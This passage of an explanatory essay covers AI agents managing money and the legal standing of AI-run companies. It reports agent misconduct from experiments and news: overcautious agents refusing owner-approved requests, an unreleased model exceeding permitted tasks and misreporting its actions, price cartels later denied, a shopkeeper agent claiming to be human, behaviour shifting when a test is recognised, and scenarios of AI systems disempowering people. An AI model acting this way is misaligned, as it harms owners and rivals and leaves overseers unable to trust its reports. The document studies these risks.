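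An AI trustee could have helped with some of the failures above. It wouldn't tire of refusing heirs' requests. It might have run Thellusson's estate for almost nothing, and it wouldn't have bought land to suit the family. It could also have noticed that Philadelphia was running out of apprentices and suggested another kind of loan.

A court ordered Holdeen's trusts to stop accumulating, and outsiders have changed the rules for long-lived funds many other times. Soon after independence, many American states banned charitable trusts, partly because the English statute behind them had given the Church of England a supervisory role, according to Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2022). Congress passed payout rules and an investment tax in 1969 that applied to the trust Wells had set up in 1956, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision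 Denying Termination of Charitable Trust*. In 2017 Congress introduced a 1.4% tax on the investment income of the richest private universities, and in 2025 it raised the top rate to 8%. If an endowment earns 10%, a tax at the top rate takes 0.8% of the endowment a year.

Outsiders can sometimes change what a trust does without a new law. Albert Barnes left instructions that his art collection should stay where he had hung it, outside Philadelphia. The trustees wanted to move it into the city, and three large donors offered to help raise $150 million if a court approved. The judge called their support an important consideration and allowed the move, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests*. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell the company to get more money for the orphans' school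 the trust supports. The trustees dropped the sale after Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to halt it because the town might lose jobs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Dangerous Precedent for Donors*.

These examples come from disputes that reached courts and newspapers, so they exaggerate how often founders lose. Some Oxford and Cambridge colleges have kept their endowments for more than 700 years. Henry VIII seized the property of about 800 monasteries between 1536 and 1541 but left the colleges alone. The colleges had spent most of their income on teaching and scholars, which gave powerful people a reason to preserve them. A fund that reinvests everything has no such supporters until it starts paying out, and Thellusson's will shows that Parliament may act against such a fund because of a forecast.

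Trammell has argued that the long list of failed perpetual charities is less discouraging than it looks. Many were waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments, and a single conquest could destroy hundreds at once, so their failures are not independent. If a wave of expropriation has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, a waqf has only a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years, but the loss of a thousand waqfs in one region may reflect a single unlucky event. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent*, a skeptical reply to Trammell, argues that most charities close well before any planned end date and that no clever legal structure will make one last for centuries.

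Spreading a fund across countries would help a little. If ten funds in different regions each faced that 0.5% risk independently, there would be about a 6.5% chance that at least one lasted a thousand years. The chance would be smaller if the risks were linked because governments copied each other's taxes or acted together.

Making the instructions more binding doesn't lower this risk, and could raise it if the fund then looked unstoppable. An AI trustee that obeyed the courts would have to give way if they overrode the founder's terms, as Holdeen's trustees did. If it could defy the courts, it might follow those terms for a thousand years, but the heirs would have no recourse if it had misunderstood them or stopped following them.

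## How AI agents behave when they manage money for others

An AI trustee that follows a founder's terms for centuries is still hypothetical, but AI agents already manage simulated funds, run real shops and conduct small negotiations. An agent that loses its owner's money in these tests may be incompetent, may have obeyed somebody other than the owner, or may have pursued an aim of its own. Each cause needs a different remedy. Incompetence tends to fade as models improve, and an owner can make an agent less likely to obey the wrong person by making clear whose instructions count. But an agent with its own aims becomes more dangerous as its skill grows.

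### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated portfolio at an invented firm, Apex Capital. Each model's goal, given in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede everything else), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The model traded quarter by quarter. The available shares fell into two groups, one for each goal, so money invested in one goal couldn't serve the other.

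Meanwhile, messages pushed the model towards the other goal. News stories praised the fund's competitors and stakeholders complained about the fund's direction, but nobody directly told the model to change course. Arike and colleagues measured goal drift as the drop in the share of money the model put into the right stocks, compared with the share it put there without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2.

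The experiment covered four models, with 20 runs for each condition. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, managers told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and managers told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. But the drift almost disappeared when the prompt included a few emphatic sentences telling the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

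The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. An email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. This looks like misplaced obedience, since the models gave way to people who had no authority to change the goal.

In a second experiment, closer to delegated accumulation, Arike and colleagues told the models to make money first, as a step towards the real goal of cutting emissions. The model had to notice for itself when the fund passed a threshold, such as $5 billion, and then start buying low-emission shares and selling polluting ones. A family that lets a delegate grow its fortune for decades before spending it on some purpose relies on the same kind of switch, and risks the delegate coming to treat making money as the goal itself.

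Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched reliably even after 64 quarters (16 simulated years) of making money. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong shares after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy new ones they shouldn't have. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right shares but kept more of the old ones the longer it had spent making money. A family's delegate could fail the same way, sending each year's new income to the family's chosen charity but leaving the accumulated fortune where it was.

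Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the money-making years with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so length alone did not explain it. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, the models that had drifted most also tended to continue producing nonsense. This suggests that the models were copying their earlier behavior, and so failed to switch because of a kind of incompetence rather than a preference for profit. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

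### When one manager takes over from another

Newer models mostly pass the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba the profit goal with an emphatic prompt. Every model except the old GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero drift across 30 quarters of pressure.

Menon and colleagues then gave each new model the record of a fund that GPT-4o mini had already run badly for 30 quarters, and asked it to manage the next ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been faultless on their own, continued to drift from the goal. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

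In a harder version, the goal changed after 32 quarters and the new model took over ten quarters later. Only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within ten more quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones, even though the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

A successor can therefore pick up its predecessor's errors by reading the files, even if neither intends harm. The experiment involved only one handover, and all the new models in the experiment's first version continued the same bad record from a weak model, so it doesn't show that errors grow from one successor to the next. Most models also recovered well in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where they had to rank patients.

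An owner could give each new manager the original instructions and a list of the holdings but not the full history. That would remove the last manager's bad example, along with anything useful that manager had learned. Summarising the history is also risky. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists compressing an agent's record among the causes of drift, because it can silently erase information.

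Owners and their heirs also change their minds. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually did too. Nobody announced the change, so the models that kept pursuing profit may have missed it.

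In another test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user then asked for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude consistently did what the user asked. In a family trust, the system prompt might contain the founder's terms, and the user's message might come from an heir entitled to amend them or from a stranger who isn't. An agent that always follows the same source will be wrong in some of these cases, so it needs to know who is writing and what that person is allowed to decide.

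A model's steadiness in one job is a poor guide to its steadiness in another. GPT-5-mini was one of the two most reliable fund managers. But in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), where models wrote software under rules that conflicted with privacy or security, it drifted furthest towards those safety-related values. All three models tested broke their rules more often when someone appealed to such a value to pressure them. An agent managing money might therefore resist appeals to greed but still give way to a convincing argument about safety.

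### A year in charge of a vending machine

Tests that use simulated businesses measure competence over much longer runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model operates a vending machine. Each task is simple, but models often performed worse as a run went on. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the better models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model running out of room for its records.

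Andon Labs, the San Francisco company behind the test, has since made it harder. Each model now starts with $500 and runs its vending machine for a simulated year, during which suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. GPT-5.1 did worse because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a firm that had closed, and bought soda at $2.40 a can.

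By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-6 Astra ended with about 31 times its starting money, but a $100 million fund couldn't grow like that because a single vending machine can't absorb that much investment. The pace of improvement matters more to owners. Anyone still using Opus 4.6 in September would have earned about half as much as someone who had switched to the new leader. An owner who wants to keep up may therefore have to replace the agent several times a year, and each new agent could inherit its predecessor's mistakes.

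Andon Labs also runs an Arena, in which several models compete at the same location. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so. It also sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

In a later round, the models could write to each other under human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A Japanese summary on the news site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models, five days before the press reported Opus 5's part in the collusion.

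These agents had instructions to finish with as much money as possible, and they cheated other people to do it, but none betrayed its owner. Real owners could still suffer, since price-fixing is illegal in most countries and courts can fine a company for it. An agent that behaves this way might also deceive its owner, but the Arena tests only how it treats rivals.

Carlsmith and Christiano feared that scruples would slow growth, and test results for Claude Opus 4.8 bear on that question. The model improved in alignment but earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and Andon Labs found no sign of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists among its robot tests, so it may have earned less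 because it was weaker in general.

An agent's final balance doesn't explain why it succeeded or failed, and *AutoVend* (2026) criticizes judging agents by that total for the same reason. Researchers have built similar tests around online shops, a supermarket and groups of vending machines, and some of these trace gains and losses to particular decisions. An owner choosing a delegate needs that detail, because a manager who made money by overcharging desperate customers poses a different risk from one who found a cheap supplier.

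### Shopkeepers who want to please

When real people can talk to the agent, many try to trick it. Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with equipment from Andon Labs. The first shopkeeper, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it told people that it was a human in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a system that showed the agent what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic.

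Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved about eight of the shopkeeper's requests to go easy on a customer for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which makes this a small practical example of the problem with having a copy of the manager check its work.

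Neither agent was good at judging who had authority. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company backed one name. The shopkeeper accepted this and then announced that a staff member named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in. Both agents were also ready to lock in a price for a large January delivery of onions, which would have broken a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. They cancelled the deal when an employee told them about the law.

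Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as friends. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal exploited this tendency in their own AI-run kiosk, which started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A growth-seeking rival would have strong reasons to exploit an owner's delegate in the same way. Even a loyal delegate can lose its owner a fortune if it gives money to anyone who asks nicely.

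Andon Labs then tried a larger shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude, chose the stock and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it failed to schedule anyone for opening day and did not tell applicants at first that their only boss would be an AI. Humans helped with the lease and permits, and Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff.

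An AI-run store in San Francisco was losing money fast by September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a local news report. The founders had not expected to make money. Rent alone is $90,000 a year, so a human shopkeeper might have failed there too. Without a human-run competitor to compare it with, we can't tell how much of the loss was the agent's fault.

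Trading contests have a similar weakness. In autumn 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained around 22% and DeepSeek about 5%, while the other four had lost between roughly 30% and 60%. The models could borrow to make larger bets in a volatile market, so luck probably had a large effect on the ranking. Still, the contest shows that several capable models would take risks no cautious owner would want. By the Kelly rule, they may have bet far too much even if their forecasts were sound.

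### Whether the stronger agent gets better terms

An honest and careful delegate can still lose money if the other party's agent bargains better. Kulveit's worry about unequal AI representatives is partly a prediction that this will happen. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested it with real goods. An AI interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and how. Their agents, with a budget of $100 each, then traded in an office marketplace where nobody could intervene. In the version whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

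The researchers ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This random assignment is the experiment's main strength, because the agent people got didn't depend on what they had to sell.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the average price was about $20. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

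People with weaker agents hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. People may have cared more about getting something they liked than about a few dollars. A satisfied owner is especially likely to overlook such losses, because they can still buy everything they want after paying a slightly worse price.

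Instructions made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. An owner may therefore be unable to make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain harder.

Other studies disagree about whether stronger agents get buyers better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets and found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than when both sides had strong agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found the reverse in bargaining between a retailer and its supplier. GPT-4o mini earned the buyer an expected $2,782, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. GPT-4o mini came out ahead even though it failed to reach a deal 15% of the time and accepted irrational terms about another 12% of the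 time. GPT-5.2 tended to settle on balanced terms, which might be fair but are not what a buyer wants from its agent.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) simulated the sale of a house and found that the very small GPT-4.1-nano often captured the entire gain when it acted as the seller. GPT-4o mini did poorly as a seller even when it had the stronger position. In some versions of the simulation, it kept settling at $225,000 regardless of which side had the advantage. That was the buyer's target price in at least one set of instructions, so the model may have been anchoring on a number in its prompt.

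Bargaining may depend on habits from training as well as on general ability, which would explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. A strong model that tends to split the difference may lose to a weak one that keeps repeating its offer. Project Deal compared two models from the same family, which probably have similar habits, so it better isolates the effect of ability. But its market was a friendly one among colleagues, and most of the goods cost less than a restaurant meal.

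Whether a bargaining disadvantage compounds depends on how often the owner trades. Suppose a fund buys private assets worth 20% of its value each year and pays 2% too much for them. It loses 0.4% of its value a year, so after about 170 years it has half as much wealth as a fund that pays the right price. If it pays 12% too much, roughly as Haiku's buyers did, this takes less than 30 years. A fund that mostly holds a broad share index, where nobody bargains over the price, would lose almost nothing.

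*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to reduce the gap in ability between agents, such as giving everyone access to an adequate agent, or letting agents check each other's credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability wouldn't work well for an owner who needs something that only a much stronger party can sell. The paper also suggests that personal agents could reduce the power large online platforms have over their users.

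### Secrets, pressure and the wrong side

Bargaining well depends partly on keeping information private. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as control over information in both directions. A loyal agent doesn't reveal things an opponent could exploit, such as the highest price the owner would pay, and it isn't taken in by misleading claims. In a test with 10,298 samples from six fields, neither general ability nor the usual safety training guaranteed loyalty.

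They then trained small models in negotiations against an AI opponent that tried to extract secrets and mislead them. In single exchanges, the trained models leaked information 31 to 44 percentage points less often, and their decisions became up to 29 percentage points more accurate. On several measures they came close to commercial models that are presumably much larger. This suggests that owners of modest means could get agents with this kind of loyalty cheaply. However, a model that has learnt to resist one AI opponent may still fall for a trick that opponent never tried.

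Agents can also guard their owner's interests too strictly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examined agents that talk to their owner in one channel and to a counterparty in another. Some gave in under pressure, leaked secrets or revealed how much their side wanted a deal. Others refused requests that the owner had specifically approved. The paper tested two remedies, but agents that leaked less also refused more legitimate requests, and neither remedy improved both at once.

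An overcautious agent misses deals, while one that leaks information gets worse terms in the deals it makes. Owners who already have enough might prefer the cautious agent, because missing a good investment doesn't make them less comfortable, though their wealth would grow more slowly.

### Agents with aims of their own

Most of these tests can't show whether an agent has its own long-term aims, because the researchers supply the goal and measure how well the agent follows it. Arike and colleagues say they did not study goals that a model acquires in training, but they cite other work in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This tendency matters to owners because an agent that resists changes to its values may also resist new instructions from heirs.

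In the business tests, some odd behaviour looks like agents pursuing interests of their own, but it probably isn't. The shopkeeper and chief executive agents in Project Vend sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". This used computing time but didn't move money to anyone, and Anthropic mostly stopped it with firmer instructions. In Project Deal, one agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself, but only because the person it represented had told it to choose one.

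Developers have found more serious problems in their strongest models. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and didn't always report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority.

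An agent that exceeds its instructions may be pursuing the owner's goal too eagerly, like the models that fixed prices in the Arena, rather than a goal of its own. But growth-seeking owners will want a persistent delegate, and if persistent agents are also more likely to overreach, satisfied owners who hire the most effective accumulator will get the one most likely to ignore their limits. Inaccurate reports are worse than overreach, because owners rely on reports to notice every other kind of failure.

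### From short tests to long service

A test of a few simulated years can't rule out rare disasters. If an agent completes five one-year simulations without ruining the business, its chance of ruin could still be as high as 45% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the risk is below 1% a year, researchers would need about 300 simulated years without a failure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Arike and colleagues' test, never buying the wrong shares in 240 runs that each covered ten quarters after the switch. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2% per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a century, or forty such periods, would be 39%. The same model did buy some of the wrong shares when it had to continue GPT-4o mini's record, which suggests that its success in the 240 runs depended on the test conditions.

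Researchers can run hundreds of simulated years in parallel, but other limits of these tests are harder to overcome. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Menon and colleagues saw in some of their transcripts. Simulated choices are also unusually clear. The fund managers had only two possible goals and could always work out which one their instructions favoured, whereas a family's wishes are usually vaguer and often conflict. Finally, good behaviour with $500 doesn't show what an agent would do if it could steal a fortune.

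Slow losses are even harder to detect from results. Suppose a delegate costs its owner one percentage point a year, and luck moves its returns about five percentage points away from a fair benchmark in a typical year. Distinguishing the loss from bad luck with reasonable confidence would take about a century of results, and by then the owner's relative wealth would have fallen by 63%. The owner of an AI agent can detect such a loss sooner by examining the agent's individual trades and messages, which human managers rarely record so completely. But someone trustworthy still has to read them, and a single simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

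A model that passes a test is also unlikely to still be managing the owner's money decades later. Project Vend used three versions of Claude within a year. A new model may be more honest than the last, as Opus 4.8 was in the vending simulation, or less reliable, as GPT-6.1 Astra was in OpenAI's tests. Owners who replace their delegates to keep up with rivals would have to repeat the tests for each new model, including tests of how it behaves with the old one's records.

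## Legal and political arrangements for keeping ownership with people

An owner who catches a delegate stealing still needs somebody to stop the theft and recover the money. James Loch's employers could count on the courts and on a government that would enforce their rulings. Owners of automated fortunes would need the same help, but states might have much less reason to give it.

### Why a state might stop serving its citizens

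Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper that recommended personal AI representatives. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can yet run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep a large population healthy, educated and fairly content, whatever its leaders prefer.

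AI could remove that need without a coup or a rebellion. A tax office can work faster by giving its files to AI, and a country that keeps a human army may fear neighbours that replace theirs with machines. Eventually the government might collect most of its revenue from automated companies and use machines to enforce its orders. People could go on voting, but leaders could ignore the result with little risk. The paper also predicts that losses in one area will cause losses in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying.

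Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. People have power when production depends on them, but also when they can do great damage, and AI may help more people make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope societies can find a safer way to keep power widely shared, much as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in a comment on their essay that a plague endangers people far more than it endangers a state run by machines. If threatening a plague did work, a self-interested state would have a reason to want fewer people moving around freely. Sabotaging power lines would hurt a machine-run state more than a plague would, but the co-author expects AI to make dissent easier to detect and revolts harder to win.

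Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that this outlook may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, especially the old. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one later. Neither protection would hold if people lost their political power to machines, which never retire.

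Trammell and Ho also explain how such payments might last. Other citizens' taxes support the legal system that a rich citizen faces for cheating on taxes, and those citizens keep paying because they would face the same punishment. In principle, wealthy owners could even refuse to do business with any owner who doesn't give to the rest of the population. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this, because a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it.

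### What AI owners would lose by robbing people

Property law could also protect people because AI systems and companies need it too. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values and more about whether they share human laws. Robots that relied on those laws to deal with each other would be reluctant to undermine them by robbing humans.

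A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that people own a fraction $h$ of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems seize everything that people have, they gain $h$, but each of them may then fear being next. Suppose that this fear costs them a fraction $c$ of what they already owned, through lost trade, cancelled investments and spending on guards. Robbery doesn't pay if

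$$h<c(1-h).$$

If people own half of all wealth, no fear is large enough to deter the robbery, since $c$ would have to exceed 100%. If people own 20%, $c$ must exceed 25%, and if they own 1%, $c$ only has to be slightly more than 1%. So if $c$ stays the same, people become safer as their share shrinks.

But robbing people might not frighten AI owners. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Native American nations had a right to occupy their land but couldn't sell it to private buyers. Native nations lost most of their territory, yet settlers went on trusting their own deeds because the law treated the two groups' property differently. If courts came to treat human owners as a separate class, $c$ could be close to zero. People would probably be safer holding the same shares and contracts as AI owners, under the same rules.

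### What an AI agent can own today

American law doesn't recognise an AI agent as an owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because the author is normally the first owner of the copyright and a machine can't own property.

Some US states have tried to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

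These laws keep legal title away from AI but do less to keep control with people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every corporate director to be human, but a director can approve whatever an AI system recommends. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a more radical method, in which someone sets up a limited liability company whose rules require it to follow a program's decisions, then resigns as its only member. The program would then control a company that nobody owned. Under a uniform law that many states have used as a model, such a company normally has to close after 90 days without a member, but state laws differ and the method remains largely untested.

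An AI agent can already make binding contracts for its owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An owner may therefore have to honour a bad deal that their agent agreed to.

Courts and legislatures have also resisted attempts to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under a California law in force since January 2026, people who develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

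An owner's legal protection against the agent depends on who supplies the agent. An American firm that sells automated investment advice generally owes its clients the same duties of care and loyalty as a human adviser, so the owner could sue the firm for favouring itself. An owner who runs their own agent on a model rented from a developer would save on fees. But the agent owes them no legal duty and the developer's contract may exclude most claims, so they would probably have no one to sue if the agent lost their money.

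### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to make the law more welcoming to companies run by AI. In mid-2026 it sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the bill's definition of an automated company, one that does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and use its own assets to pay for any harm its agents caused, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

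iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would hold the property, rights and debts. The AI itself wouldn't become a legal person. But the original text removed much of the human role in managing the company, and computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that it even allowed boards made up of AI agents.

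The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which follow rules programmed into a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), these could operate without shareholders but would still need a human representative to sign documents and a human founder with unlimited liability for obligations taken on at formation. However, Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026) reports that officials told senators only organisations willing to identify their members and ultimate beneficiaries would qualify. It is therefore unclear whether a company with no owners could register.

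Such a company would be a serious competitor to human owners because it could reinvest all its profits forever. It would also be a clear example of the newcomers in Millidge's leakage argument, since any wealth it gained would leave human ownership and might never return.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would leave no clearly accountable person behind a company's decisions. President Javier Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, June 2026) that legal personhood is more useful the riskier a company is, because it gives victims assets to claim. He also argued that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, as Harari had said, an AI has more at stake than a human executive who fears prison, so it should be more careful.

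Milei is right that victims are better off suing a company with assets than a program with none. But if an automated company with $1 million causes $5 million of harm, its victims can recover at most $1 million, while a personally liable operator might have to pay the rest. His point about bankruptcy is weaker, because bankruptcy closes the company but the model that ran it could soon be running many others.

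Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that registers companies, told senators that a protocol programmed to obey the law always will. The Buenos Aires computer scientists say this isn't true of AI, because nobody can guarantee that current systems will follow their rules in every situation. They also warn that people too far removed from the consequences of automated decisions may supervise less. A satisfied family might like the liability rule as an investor, since it could lose no more than it invested, but it would be less protected if somebody else's automated company harmed it.

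The bill made little progress. In August the governing party revived the committee debate despite criticism of the plan (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). On 20 August its Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced changes that would make identifiable people answer for automated companies. El Cronista's sources said the minister behind the bill had agreed to them. In September the companies regulator introduced some other parts of the reform by resolution, including capital contributions in cryptocurrency (Ámbito, *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio*, 2026).

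The government then called a special session of Congress for December and listed the eleven matters it could consider. Neither El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) nor La Nación's *El Gobierno confirmó el temario de sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) includes the companies bill in its list. Unless the government adds the bill, Argentina won't have automated companies before 2027, and any it allows later will probably need humans responsible for them.

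### Who would hold the capital

Rules about ownership do little for people who own almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the income from advanced AI by how much control over the capital each gives people. A basic income paid in cash gives the least control, because recipients can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.

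Personal capital accounts would give everyone shares. People could vote as shareholders and would still receive dividends if a company moved abroad. A government might forbid account holders to sell their shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons for handing out capital instead of cash, including that people might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few people who would otherwise control most of the machines.

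A ban on selling only partly makes up for a lack of motive to save, because people could still spend their dividends. If the dividends grow with the account, the loss from spending them compounds, so the rule would have to cover dividends too. At a 10% return, a $1 million account that paid out a fixed $20,000 a year and reinvested the rest would settle at 80% of the wealth of a rival who started with the same amount and spent nothing.

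The United States has a small version of such accounts. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into low-cost funds of American stocks, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. From then on they can spend it, so the law doesn't secure anyone's share for life.

These accounts would do little about disloyal managers, because millions of small shareholders can't supervise a company and would probably hand their votes to another delegate. They also wouldn't give small investors access to the best private deals. Accounts that only humans could hold might be easier to confiscate, since AI owners wouldn't see the loss as a threat to their own property.

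A public wealth fund could invest on the same scale as the largest private owners, which matters if Best and Dogra are right that good management costs about the same whatever the size of the fortune. It could also vote its shares as a single large shareholder. Unlike a tax authority, it would keep receiving dividends when companies moved abroad. Individual citizens wouldn't need a motive to save, as long as politicians kept to a spending rule.

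But the state would then be a delegate too, and citizens can't replace it with a competitor. Trammell and Patel point out that if people wanted only equal incomes, the state could own all capital, let AI entrepreneurs compete to use it, and pay everyone cash. People would then depend completely on the state continuing to pay them, which is what Kulveit and his co-authors fear. A state can end a person's claim without changing the fund, as Kuwait's government did when it revoked some Kuwaitis' citizenship.

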